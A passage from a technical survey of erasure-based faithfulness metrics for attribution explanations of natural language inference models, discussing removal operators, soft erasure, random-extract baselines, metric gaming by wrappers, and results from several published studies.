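Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, averaged scores over every explanation length from nothing to the whole text. In the running example, ranking the clauses 1, 2, 3 gives an average comprehensiveness of (0 + 0.14 + 0.44 + 0.74)/4 = 0.33. Ranking them 2, 3, 1 gives (0 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.74)/4 = 0.20. The worst ranking scores more than half as much as the best, mainly because every ranking's average includes the same 0.74 for removing the entire premise.

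### Redundant evidence

Clause 1 is a good extract by most standards, since the model's probability reaches 0.90 with that clause alone. But its comprehensiveness is only 0.14, because clauses 2 and 3 keep the probability at 0.80 when clause 1 is removed.

The low score correctly shows that the model didn't need clause 1, but it is misleading if taken to mean that the model didn't use the clause. Adding the other clauses to the extract would raise comprehensiveness to 0.74, but the extract would then be the whole premise and explain nothing.

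Some of this comes from the model adjusting to the shortened text. A transformer computes new attention weights for each input, so it may rely on clauses 2 and 3 only when clause 1 is missing. Huang and Chan therefore run their tests twice, once with new attention weights and once with the weights fixed at their values for the full input. They take the first to show which words the model could use and the second to show what the words contributed in the original context. A drawback of the second is that it combines weights from one text with the contents of another, which never happens in ordinary use.

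### Inputs unlike the training data

A premise reduced to "and the players went home" is out of distribution for a model trained on complete texts. Hooker and colleagues objected earlier that an experimenter can't tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't find this convincing for a single trained model, arguing that the removal clearly caused the change in its output and that a model trained on shortened texts would be a different model.

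Hase and colleagues object that erasure can give a model inputs unlike its training data. People take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from that data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random starting weights and other choices that nobody meant the explanation to describe. In their example, a BERT model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the experimenter replaces it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Every score therefore depends on the model's output for an input containing only the mask token, which the model never saw during sentiment training.

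They compared five removal operators:

| Removal operator | What it does to a word |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Takes the word out and closes the gap |
| Mask token | Puts a placeholder in its position |
| Zero vector | Sets its embedding to zeros |
| Attention mask | Stops the model from attending to it |
| Marginalising | Averages the output over replacement words that a language model proposes |

Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa models on SNLI and on a sentiment dataset, using ten random seeds for each. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each operator and took the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unlike the model's training data the resulting inputs were. The attention mask and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. For RoBERTa on SNLI, accuracy with the better of the two was up to 5.5 points higher than with the third-best operator. *Learning from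 Sufficient Rationales* reports similar sufficiency scores for deletion and masking across six datasets, so the choice of operator may matter less for some tests.

One proposed fix is to retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features from the training and test data, trained a new model and measured its performance. The new model has seen shortened texts in training, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, object that it is no longer the model that needed explaining. The method also evaluates large sets of extracts together, so it can't test the extract for a single premise-hypothesis pair. If the evidence is redundant, the new model can learn to rely on whatever remains, which on SNLI could be the wording of the hypothesis.

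Hase and colleagues instead train the model on masked inputs. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on erased inputs and almost eliminated the differences between erasure operators. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

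The extra training also worsened the best sufficiency score that Hase and colleagues found on SNLI by trying random extracts, from −1.5 to 15.4 points. Lower is better, and 100 points is a probability of 1. The ordinary models had scored better because some odd fragments happened to make them very confident.

This repair doesn't help someone who wants to understand a model that is already trained. It can also produce wrong labels in natural language inference. If only "and the" remains of the flooded-match premise, the training label is still entailment, although the correct label is neutral. Training on many such copies could teach a model to guess from the hypothesis alone, a habit that explanations ought to expose.

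Some erasure tests fill the gaps with plausible words, as the marginalising operator does. This operator needs many runs of the model, and Hase and colleagues found it too computationally demanding to use in training. It also did poorly in their comparison, often losing over 10 points more accuracy than the best operator. A fluent replacement can add new evidence. If the language model fills the gap in "The match was ___ at noon" with "played" or "won", the test measures the NLI model's response to a different claim rather than to a missing one.

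### Random extracts of equal size

Removing words tends to lower a model's confidence even when the words are unimportant. An extract's scores therefore mean little until the experimenter compares them with those of random extracts.

On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues report an average sufficiency of 0.583 for extracts chosen by attention and 0.487 for random ones. Lower is better, so attention did worse than chance. On comprehensiveness, where higher is better, attention scored 0.105, only slightly above the 0.081 for random extracts.

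The random extracts need to be the same size as the real one. In the running example, a random single clause has an average comprehensiveness of (0.14 + 0.02 + 0.02)/3 = 0.06, and a random pair of clauses averages (0.44 + 0.44 + 0.04)/3 = 0.31. Clause 1 scores 0.14, which is well above average for one clause but would be below average for a pair.

Matching random extracts to the original extract by size alone may not give a fair comparison for premise–hypothesis pairs. If the extract takes two words from the premise and one from the hypothesis, the random ones should too, because a word in the hypothesis usually matters more than a word in a longer premise. Removing one unbroken phrase also leaves more readable text than removing scattered words, so an extract that is an unbroken phrase should be compared with other unbroken phrases. Testing fifty random extracts per pair takes 100 more model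 runs if the experimenter measures both scores.

Basu and Chakraborty's faithfulness score builds in the comparison by measuring the share of random word sets that the extract beats. A relative score also avoids the need to interpret a sufficiency of, say, 0.2 by itself. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* argues that sufficiency mostly reflects the effect of the words outside the extract, and that its value is vague in absolute terms. With the same human-marked words on e-SNLI, BERT's average sufficiency differed widely from those of three other models of similar size.

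Beating the average random extract is a weak test, however. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, LIME's extracts scored much better than that average but often far below the best extract found by random search. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. Random search, one of their methods, used those runs to try random extracts and kept the one that scored best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points.

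### Soft erasure

Suppose two methods both select clauses 1 and 2 of the flooded match example. One scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and the other scores them 0.5 each. The usual tests remove or keep each selected unit completely, so they can't distinguish the two methods.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, damage each word in proportion to its score instead. They set a random share of the entries in its embedding vector to zero:

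x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. For soft sufficiency, q is the word's attribution score aᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, so important words keep most of their entries. For soft comprehensiveness, q is 1 − aᵢ, so important words lose most of them. Both tests use every word, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a length for the extract.

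Zhao and Aletras also divide each change by the change from blanking the whole input. If an empty premise stands in for a blank input, the total change for the flooded match is 0.74. Clause 1's ordinary comprehensiveness then becomes 0.14/0.74 = 0.19, and its sufficiency becomes 1 − 0.04/0.74 = 0.95, on a scale where higher is better. This makes it easier to compare scores between models that rely on the input to different degrees.

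To check the new tests, they counted how often each one preferred real attribution scores to random ones:

| Test | Hard erasure | Soft erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure improved both tests, but the best of the four scores is barely above the 0.5 that a coin toss would get if there were no ties. Ties may partly explain the low scores, because the formulas turn every rise in confidence into a zero and a tie doesn't count as a preference. The scores are averages over five attribution methods and four datasets, none of which is a standard NLI dataset. Soft erasure can at most reduce the out-of-distribution problem, because half-blanked vectors don't correspond to words either.

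Huang and Chan found a further fault. The scores decide how much of the text survives, so a method with higher scores overall keeps more of it and can look more sufficient for that reason alone. Here is an invented case with three clauses:

| Method | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Expected share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 70% |
| B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 51% |

Method B's scores are the squares of method A's, so the two rank the clauses identically. Method A would probably do better on soft sufficiency, because it keeps more of the premise.

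Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i. With π = 0.51, method A gets α = 2 and method B gets α = 1, so their adjusted scores and expected results are the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π between 0 and 1 and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

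The correction can't always reach its target, because a score of exactly zero stays at zero under any positive power. If a method gives zero to half the tokens, it can't reach a target above 50%. Huang and Chan also correct the version of soft erasure for language models, which blanks whole word vectors at random instead of separate entries. The texts it produces therefore still have whole words missing, which soft erasure was meant to avoid.

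### Optimising for the tests

Chrysostomou and Aletras chose extracts by how much removing them changed the model's output, and these extracts did well on comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah go further, arguing that if these tests measure the quality of an explanation, the simplest method is to search for the ranking of words that scores best on them.

Their search starts with no words ranked and tries each one in first place. It keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats until every word has a place. The target is average comprehensiveness minus average sufficiency. These are the results for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier:

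| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 4.37 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 4.75 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | |

The search might exploit quirks, such as a word that matters only in one odd fragment. Zhou and Shah tested this by adding noise to the rankings. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some tests but stayed competitive, and they concluded that any overfitting to the model was slight. However, this check used the same kind of erased text, so it can't show that the model treats fragments and complete sentences similarly. Zhou and Shah also ran a different kind of test, using planted causes, and the results were mixed.

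Hsia and colleagues altered the model and left the extracts alone. They put a wrapper around a trained classifier, with a second model that detects whether an input is complete, consists only of an extract, or has had its extract removed. The wrapper treats the three cases differently:

- For a complete input, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For an extract alone, it returns the label with a probability of 1.
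- For an input without its extract, it returns the label with a probability of 0.

The wrapper leaves predictions and extracts for ordinary inputs unchanged but greatly changes the scores. On film reviews, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based extracts from 0.18 to 0.89. Random extracts scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME's extracts scored 0.38 without it. Scores with the wrapper were not perfect, mainly because the detector sometimes made mistakes.

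In the flooded match example, a perfect wrapper would give clauses 1 and 2 the same scores, a comprehensiveness of 0.94 and a sufficiency of −0.06. No researcher would build such a model by accident, and the trick doesn't affect a comparison of attribution methods on one ordinary classifier. It matters more for a leaderboard that ranks combinations of models and explanations, since a developer could raise the scores by changing only how the model treats fragments.

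### Erasing part of a premise–hypothesis pair

Removing text from a premise-hypothesis pair can change the correct label. A competent model should switch from entailment to neutral when the only clause supporting the hypothesis is removed from the premise, and from contradiction to neutral when the only conflicting clause is removed. A high comprehensiveness score for either label can therefore reflect good reasoning about the shortened pair, as intended.

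Recording which label gains the lost probability helps explain the drop. In the earlier example, leaving out clause 1 raised the probability of neutral from 0.05 to 0.19 and left contradiction at 0.01, which fits a loss of support. A shift towards contradiction would suggest that the deletion had created a new claim, as deleting "not" does.

Neutral pairs are harder. The table shows invented probabilities for the earlier e-SNLI pair about the shirtless man in white shorts, whose hypothesis adds "running on the sidewalk".

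| What the model sees | Probability of neutral |
|---|---|
| The full pair | 0.90 |
| The premise without "white shorts" | 0.93 |
| No premise at all | 0.95 |
| The hypothesis without "running on the sidewalk" | 0.15 |

The model answers neutral because the premise doesn't mention running. Removing premise words can't change that, so "white shorts" has a comprehensiveness of −0.03. Keeping no premise words at all gives a sufficiency of −0.05, which is better than the zero that would normally count as perfect. Any premise extract therefore tends to fail the comprehensiveness test, even though an empty one passes the sufficiency test. Zhou and Shah note that attribution scores can't explain a label that depends on something absent from the input.

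Erasing from the hypothesis works better here. "Running on the sidewalk" has a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and it is the part that the premise fails to support. But erasing it leaves the model to judge a different hypothesis, which the premise does entail. A more direct test would add "He is running on the sidewalk" to the premise and check whether the label becomes entailment, although this would no longer be an erasure test.

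Experimenters also have to decide whether to allow words to be removed from the hypothesis. In four of their datasets, not including SNLI, Hase and colleagues never removed words from the question or claim, because it tells the model what to look for in the document. If an extract contains only premise words and the experimenter keeps nothing else, the model has no hypothesis to judge, so the experimenter can learn little about the extract from its output.

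A run without the premise is always worth reporting. A hypothetical model that predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" would make the same prediction without the premise. Every premise extract would have a comprehensiveness of zero, which correctly shows that the premise didn't matter. But a model that does use the premise can also score zero on a neutral pair. Swapping in a premise that entails the hypothesis separates the two cases, because only the model that uses the premise would change its prediction.

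### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, a team at Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable language models, proposed two conditions that bring several of these objections together. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An intervention is a change such as replacing a word with the mask token. The conditions are:

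- **Agreement:** the attribution scores predict the observed effect of each intervention to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training included the altered inputs, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Here, agreement means that the change in output predicted by the scores, Δ̂, is within ξ of the observed change, Δ, or |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ. It doesn't depend on human marks. Madsen and colleagues measure the change in a logit, but the flooded match example illustrates the condition with probabilities. The table assumes that the predicted fall in probability from erasing several clauses is the sum of their scores.

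| Clauses removed | Observed fall | Leave-one-out prediction | Shapley prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

Leave-one-out scores are exact for removing one clause and badly wrong for removing all three. Shapley values show the opposite pattern. With a tolerance of 0.10, each method satisfies agreement for only one of the three interventions. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interventions.

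Validity addresses the out-of-distribution objection by requiring that the model be trained on the kinds of altered input used in the test. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods such as Shapley values fail this requirement in standard practice, because zero vectors and arbitrary masks were not part of the model's training. Their own model, Steerling-8B, was trained to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, had been replaced by a mask, so masked text is in-distribution for it. They report benchmark results within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, though these are the company's own figures.

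A model trained to restore masked words could be familiar with masks and still have learned nothing about how to label a pair with half its premise missing. For an NLI classifier, it is therefore safest to treat an erasure test as valid only if the inference training included erased pairs, with labels that are correct for the remaining text.

The two conditions also don't rule out gaming. Hsia and colleagues trained their detector on erased inputs, so the wrapped system arguably satisfies validity. An attribution that assigned the whole effect to a randomly chosen extract could then predict almost perfectly what happens when that extract is removed, even though the extract had no special role when the classifier labelled the complete text.

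## What erasure tests have found for inference models

In published tests on inference models, some extracts preserve the label better than random words almost every time, and others do worse than random words. Much of this variation comes from the model, the scoring method and the removal operator. So far, agreement with human marks has been almost no help in predicting the results of these tests, so it can't yet replace them.

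### Earlier results for fine-tuned classifiers

Zaman and Belinkov avoided erasure because it gives a model unnatural inputs. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on the English MultiNLI data and gave them the same sentence pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A separate program matched words across languages. For example, "8pm" is "20 Uhr" in German, so they added the scores an explanation method gave "20" and "Uhr" and compared the sum with its score for "8pm". A method's result is the average rank correlation between its English scores and the matched scores in the other language, where 1 means the words rank the same in both languages.

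A word's vector has hundreds of entries, and a gradient method scores each entry separately. Zaman and Belinkov tried two ways of combining these into one score per word. The first averages them, which keeps the sign and, for gradient times input, ranks words exactly as the dot product xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ does. The second takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which keeps only the size.

| Method | Correlation with averaged entries | Correlation with the size only |
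|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Plain gradients (absolute values) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Gradient times input ranks best or worst in this table, depending on how the experimenter combines the entries for each word. The other methods give each word a single score and had low correlations of 0.23 for sampled Shapley values, 0.15 for leave-one-out and 0.04 for LIME. Random sampling adds noise to LIME and Shapley scores, which lowers any correlation, but leave-one-out involves no sampling.

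A weakness of the test is that unfaithful methods, as well as faithful ones, can give consistent scores across translations. Layer activation comes second in the table with 0.70, although it only reads the values inside one layer of the network. It ignores the label, so it can't show why the model chose one label over another. Even a rule that scored each word by its length would probably rank the words of an English sentence and its German translation in a similar order. Consistency is still something a faithful method should show.

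A model might also use different words in different languages, and faithful scores should then differ. Zaman and Belinkov added Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the three languages on which their models did worst, and found that consistency correlated with accuracy (r = 0.83 across seven languages). The lower consistency could come from either the attribution methods or the models themselves.

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, did use erasure. They took four sizes of DeBERTaV3, an encoder model, from 22 million to 304 million parameters, and ran LIME on 100 pairs from each dataset. They always explained the label that the model had predicted. These are the e-SNLI results, with standard errors in brackets:

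| Model size | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Overlap with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 92.0% | 0.726 (0.022) | 0.282 (0.017) |
| Small | 92.2% | 0.724 (0.026) | 0.259 (0.016) |
| Base | 93.1% | 0.764 (0.025) | 0.254 (0.016) |
| Large | 93.2% | 0.778 (0.025) | 0.256 (0.017) |

Heyen and colleagues took the rising comprehensiveness as a sign that LIME's explanations are more faithful for larger models. The gap between the smallest and largest models is 0.052, with a standard error of about 0.033 if the two scores were independent, so the rise could be due to chance. The main results also include no random extracts, so larger models might just lose more confidence when any words are removed. The scores are hard to compare with those from other studies because the paper describes averaging scores over three extract lengths but gives a formula that sums the scores.

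Heyen and colleagues read the flat overlap scores as evidence of some mismatch between LIME's explanations and the models' internal processes. That reading assumes that a more accurate model relies more on the words people would mark. Nobody had shown this, and accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Their results by label are more informative. Neutral pairs had lower comprehensiveness than contradiction pairs, probably because, as they explained, deleting words from a neutral pair often leaves another neutral pair.

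### Seven language models against random extracts

Basu and Chakraborty ran the most useful test so far for inference, because they compared every extract with random extracts of the same size under two removal operators. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 500 examples from each of four English datasets, including e-SNLI.

Each extract contained the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. The scores came either from gradients or from attention averaged over every layer and head. Basu and Chakraborty kept the extract, removed the rest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

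retention = [ s(extract kept) − s(empty input) ] / [ s(full input) − s(empty input) ]

Here, s is the model's score for its prediction. The rescaling is much the same as Zhao and Aletras's, so clause 1 of the flooded match again scores 0.95, and clause 2 scores 0.41. Basu and Chakraborty then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens and recorded the share that the extract beat, which they call the win rate. An extract no better than random should have a win rate of about 50%.

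One operator deleted the other tokens. The second replaced them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, leaving out tokens that hint at a label, so the text kept its length. These are the win rates on e-SNLI, in per cent:

| Model | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradients, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 29.5 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 66.6 | 65.5 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.4 | 42.6 | 83.7 |
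| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.1 | 67.5 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.7 | 65.5 | 55.2 |

Under deletion, attention-based extracts beat random extracts for all seven models, but gradient-based extracts did so convincingly only for the two Llama models. The gradient win rate for Llama 3.1 was 97.2% (95% interval 95.4% to 99.0%), the strongest result in the study on any dataset. It was still 90.1% with replacement text.

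Basu and Chakraborty emphasise Llama 3.2, whose attention extracts beat random ones 86.4% of the time under deletion but lost to them more than half the time under replacement. The deletion test alone would have made the explanations look faithful. Gradient extracts for the same model scored 83.7% under deletion and 83.4% under replacement, so replacement text doesn't simply confuse Llama 3.2. Something about the tokens that attention selected made them enough for the label on their own but not among other words.

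Replacement words can also add evidence. If the extract keeps "man" and "sleeping", the model's input might be "guitar man under sleeping tall". Random extracts have the same problem, so the comparison stays fair, but the win rate then measures both whether the extract is sufficient and how well it outweighs the added evidence.

On inference data, the operators disagree mostly on this one model. Changing the operator moved attention's score across a 55% threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons across all four datasets, including one of the seven on e-SNLI. Among the other six models on e-SNLI, five scores changed by less than five points, and Llama 3.1's fell by eleven points but stayed well above chance. Qwen's scores agreed most closely, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty treat such agreement as stronger evidence of faithfulness than a high score under one operator.

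Extracts did worse than random less often on e-SNLI than on the other datasets. Basu and Chakraborty found win rates below 50% in 18 of their 56 English deletion tests, and only two of those 18 were on e-SNLI (the gradient extracts for GPT-2 and LFM2).

GPT-2's 29.5% is weak evidence about gradients, because in a separate check with three different prompts, the model labelled only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, about the same as guessing.

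| Prompt for GPT-2 | Accuracy | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 63.7% | 14.7% |
| Using a verb | 31% | 95.5% | 24.0% |
| True, false or unknown | 34% | 65.9% | 68.6% |

Changing the wording moved the gradient result from far below chance to well above it. An extract can in principle be faithful to a model that guesses, but it would explain the model's response to the prompt's wording and format rather than any inference from the premise.

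The retention formula may make results for such a model more confusing. Suppose GPT-2 gives its predicted label a score of 0.40 on the full pair and 0.50 on an empty one. An extract that keeps the score at 0.45 then has a retention of 0.5, while a random set that lets it drop to 0.38 has a retention of 1.2. The random set gets the higher retention despite preserving less of the score, because the denominator is negative. Unless the software treats these cases separately, some extracts counted as worse than random would actually be better.

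Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT on 417 e-SNLI pairs with LIME, integrated gradients, attention and plain gradients. None of the four methods produced an extract significantly better than random, but the test was very strict. They used 100 random sets per pair, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, and they corrected for the number of pairs tested. If they applied the correction across all 417 pairs, no pair could count as significant unless at least 42 did. The extracts could have beaten random ones on average without reaching that level.

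They recommend using attention for inference. The deletion results in the table support this for six of the seven models. For Llama 3.1, gradients did better than attention with both deletion and replacement, and for Llama 3.2 they did much better with replacement. It would be safer to test both methods on the model in question.

A high win rate also does not show how much of the label's probability survived. If the label's probability is 0.94 on the full input, 0.50 on the extract, and 0.45 on every random set, the win rate is 100%, even though the extract is far from enough to preserve the original probability. These tests did not remove the extract and keep the rest, so they cannot show whether the model needed it.

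### Words, word pairs and span pairs

An inference label depends on how the premise relates to the hypothesis, so explanations made of word pairs should have an advantage over those made of single words. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested this on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. The study used BERT-base and BART-base, and Sun reprinted it without scientific changes in her 2026 thesis, so the results there also concern these older models.

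One study scored words, word pairs and span pairs with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, using the pair version of each method for the pairs. A span pair contains more words than a word pair, which would give it an unfair advantage in an erasure test, so the study counted the distinct tokens in the top three span pairs of each input and allowed the word and word-pair explanations the same number.

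One erasure test replaced tokens with masks and checked whether the predicted label changed. This is coarser than measuring probability. In the flooded match example, removing clause 1 lowers the probability of entailment from 0.94 to 0.80, but a test that counts changed labels would record no effect because the label is still entailment.

Two datasets, two models and three scoring methods gave 12 comparisons. Words were the most comprehensive kind of explanation in seven and word pairs in the other five. Span pairs were never the most comprehensive, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the extra words that make a span readable. When the number of tokens is fixed, each extra word, such as "the", takes the place of one that might have mattered. Span pairs were, however, the most sufficient in seven comparisons.

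Words and span pairs always did better than the random controls on comprehensiveness, while word pairs chosen with integrated gradients mostly did worse. Words also consistently beat the random controls on sufficiency, but span pairs and word pairs had trouble doing so on FEVER, where inputs are longer.

The agreement with human marks is less impressive when compared with the random column in the next table. The table gives average precision on SNLI in per cent, which is higher when an explanation ranks the marked words or pairs near the top. The first six rows compare individual tokens with the marks, and the last four compare whole pairs.

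| Model and explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, words | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| BERT, tokens in word pairs | 74.9 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| BERT, tokens in span pairs | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| BART, words | 65.7 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 73.3 |
| BART, tokens in word pairs | 84.9 | 75.9 | 86.1 | 75.3 |
| BART, tokens in span pairs | 80.2 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 70.0 |
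| BERT, whole word pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| BERT, whole span pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| BART, whole word pairs | 32.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 13.8 |
| BART, whole span pairs | 37.4 | 47.3 | 34.2 | 28.3 |

For BERT, only attention picked out marked tokens better than chance, and never by more than five points. For BART, word pairs and span pairs beat chance by up to 13 points, but single words beat it only slightly with attention and did worse than chance with the other two methods. The last four rows support pairs more strongly. Attention-based span pairs on BERT scored 57.4, against 33.8 for random ones, so the model's attention between the sentences tends to link the phrases that people link. Shapley-based span pairs on the same model did worse than random ones.

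Sun and colleagues also tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do. They trained a second model to imitate BERT's SNLI labels, with the extract marked in its input. Without an extract, the second model reached an F1 of 84.7. With marked span pairs it reached 86.7 to 88.9, compared with 85.7 to 87.4 for words and 85.3 to 86.6 for word pairs. For BART, span pairs raised F1 by 6.6 to 7.9 points.

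These gains are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. The reported comparison is with a model that sees no extract, so it doesn't show how much random marks would have helped. The choice of words in an extract can also leak the label, although Sun and colleagues argue that an extract can't do this because it adds no new words. Because e-SNLI workers marked no premise words in neutral pairs, anyone who saw where the marks fell could often recognise such a pair without reading it. The words an attribution method selects could reveal the label in a similar way.

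### Faithful extracts and plausible ones

If extracts that matched the human marks were usually faithful, researchers could skip the extra model runs and compare words. The near-zero correlations that Basu and Chakraborty found between overlap and win rate on e-SNLI break down by model and scoring method:

| Model | Scores | Correlation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Attention | 0.016 | 462 |
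| GPT-2 | Gradients | −0.018 | 493 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Attention | 0.033 | 370 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Gradients | 0.019 | 487 |
| Mistral 7B | Attention | 0.016 | 351 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradients | 0.012 | 485 |

Samples of this size are large enough to detect a strong relation, but they could miss a weak one. The largest correlation was for DeepSeek's attention scores, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.13. Even at the top of that range, overlap with the marks would account for less than 2% of the variation in win rates.

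Of the six rows, the attention rows for DeepSeek and Mistral give the best evidence. GPT-2 was guessing the labels, so its two rows have no inference to explain. The gradient extracts for DeepSeek and Mistral beat random ones only 55% and 51% of the time, which leaves little faithfulness for plausibility to correlate with. Basu and Chakraborty did not report the correlation for the Llama models or Qwen, where extracts beat random ones by the widest margins and a correlation would have been most likely to appear.

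The fixed extract length also distorts the overlap score. People marked far more words in entailment pairs than in neutral ones, so an extract with 20% of the words can reach an overlap of at most about 0.5 on a typical entailment pair and 0.8 on a typical neutral one. Mixing the labels in one correlation could hide a relation that exists within each label. Calculating a separate correlation for each label would show whether it does, without new experiments.

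Sun and colleagues found a tension between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, rather than no relation. Span pairs agreed best with the pairs people had linked but scored worst on comprehensiveness, while Shapley values tended to score well on comprehensiveness and badly on agreement. Sun and colleagues compared kinds of explanation, whereas Basu and Chakraborty compared individual inputs within one method, so both results can hold.

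Plausibility also can't be measured against a single standard. *LiTEx* (2025), which classifies the reasons people wrote for e-SNLI labels, deals with cases in which annotators agree on the label but give different reasons for it. In the flooded match example, one person might mark "called off" and another "went home" to explain the same answer, "entailment". An extract that showed "went home" would then overlap completely with the second person's marks and not at all with the first's.

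Keeping only one person's marks in a dataset adds noise to the overlap score. This noise pushes correlations toward zero and may help explain why LIME's overlap stayed near 0.26 in the tests by Heyen and colleagues while the models became slightly more accurate. Collecting several sets of marks and scoring an extract against the closest one would be fairer to unusual but reasonable explanations, though the score would still measure only plausibility.

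### Whether sufficient marks help a model learn

If the words that humans marked are nearly enough for a model to predict the label, training the model to attend to them could make it more accurate. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* on six datasets, including e-SNLI, where the marks cover 21% of the tokens. They fine-tuned four models of 110 to 160 million parameters, two that read in both directions (BERT and ModernBERT) and two that read from left to right (Pythia and GPT-Neo).

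They first measured how much of each model's confidence in a label survived on the marked words alone. Then they trained a second version with an extra term in its objective:

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â)

L_task penalises wrong labels, and L_attention penalises the distance between the model's attention weights â and the human marks a, which are 1 for each word someone marked and 0 for the rest. The second version used the marks only in training. Their contribution is measured as its F1 on ordinary test inputs divided by the first version's F1, and a ratio above 1 is a gain.

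Highly sufficient marks did not predict a gain. The extra training could help models classify texts from a new domain, especially BERT, but the results varied by task and model. Kamp and colleagues also trained models to find the marked words and compared them with a baseline that gave every word the more common tag. Success at this task was also unrelated to sufficiency.

Earlier work on inference was more encouraging. Kamp and colleagues cite experiments by Stacey and colleagues (2022), who improved inference models on both familiar and new domains by training their attention on human explanations. Such an improvement would show that the words people marked contain useful information about the task, but not that an unmodified model had been using them.

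The finding is also a reason not to treat a good sufficiency score as evidence that the human marks are good. A model with hypothesis-only bias can make a very confident prediction from "sleeping" alone. The mark would then count as sufficient, and training the model to attend to "sleeping" would strengthen the bias.

### Extracts that a model names when asked

Instead of using an attribution method, a user can ask a language model which words mattered. If the model answers with words from the input, the answer is an extract, and an experimenter can test it by erasure like any other extract. Ordinary training does not ensure that these words affected the label, because the model can generate them the same way it generates any other text.

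In *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) based their tests on the principle that a model should no longer be able to give its answer once the words it named as important are hidden. They asked the model for the important words, hid them and repeated the original question in a new conversation. The tasks included RTE, a two-label inference dataset. According to Basu and Chakraborty, the main result was that faithfulness depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task.

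Redundant evidence is also a problem for this test. If the explanation for the flooded match example is "called off" and the model still predicts "entailment" after that phrase is removed, the explanation may still correctly identify evidence the model used, because the other clauses are nearly enough by themselves.

Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) compared attribution scores with models' own explanations on datasets including e-SNLI, and found the attribution scores more faithful. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports that the attribution scores also agreed better with human annotations. This may be surprising, because language models are trained on a great deal of human explanation.

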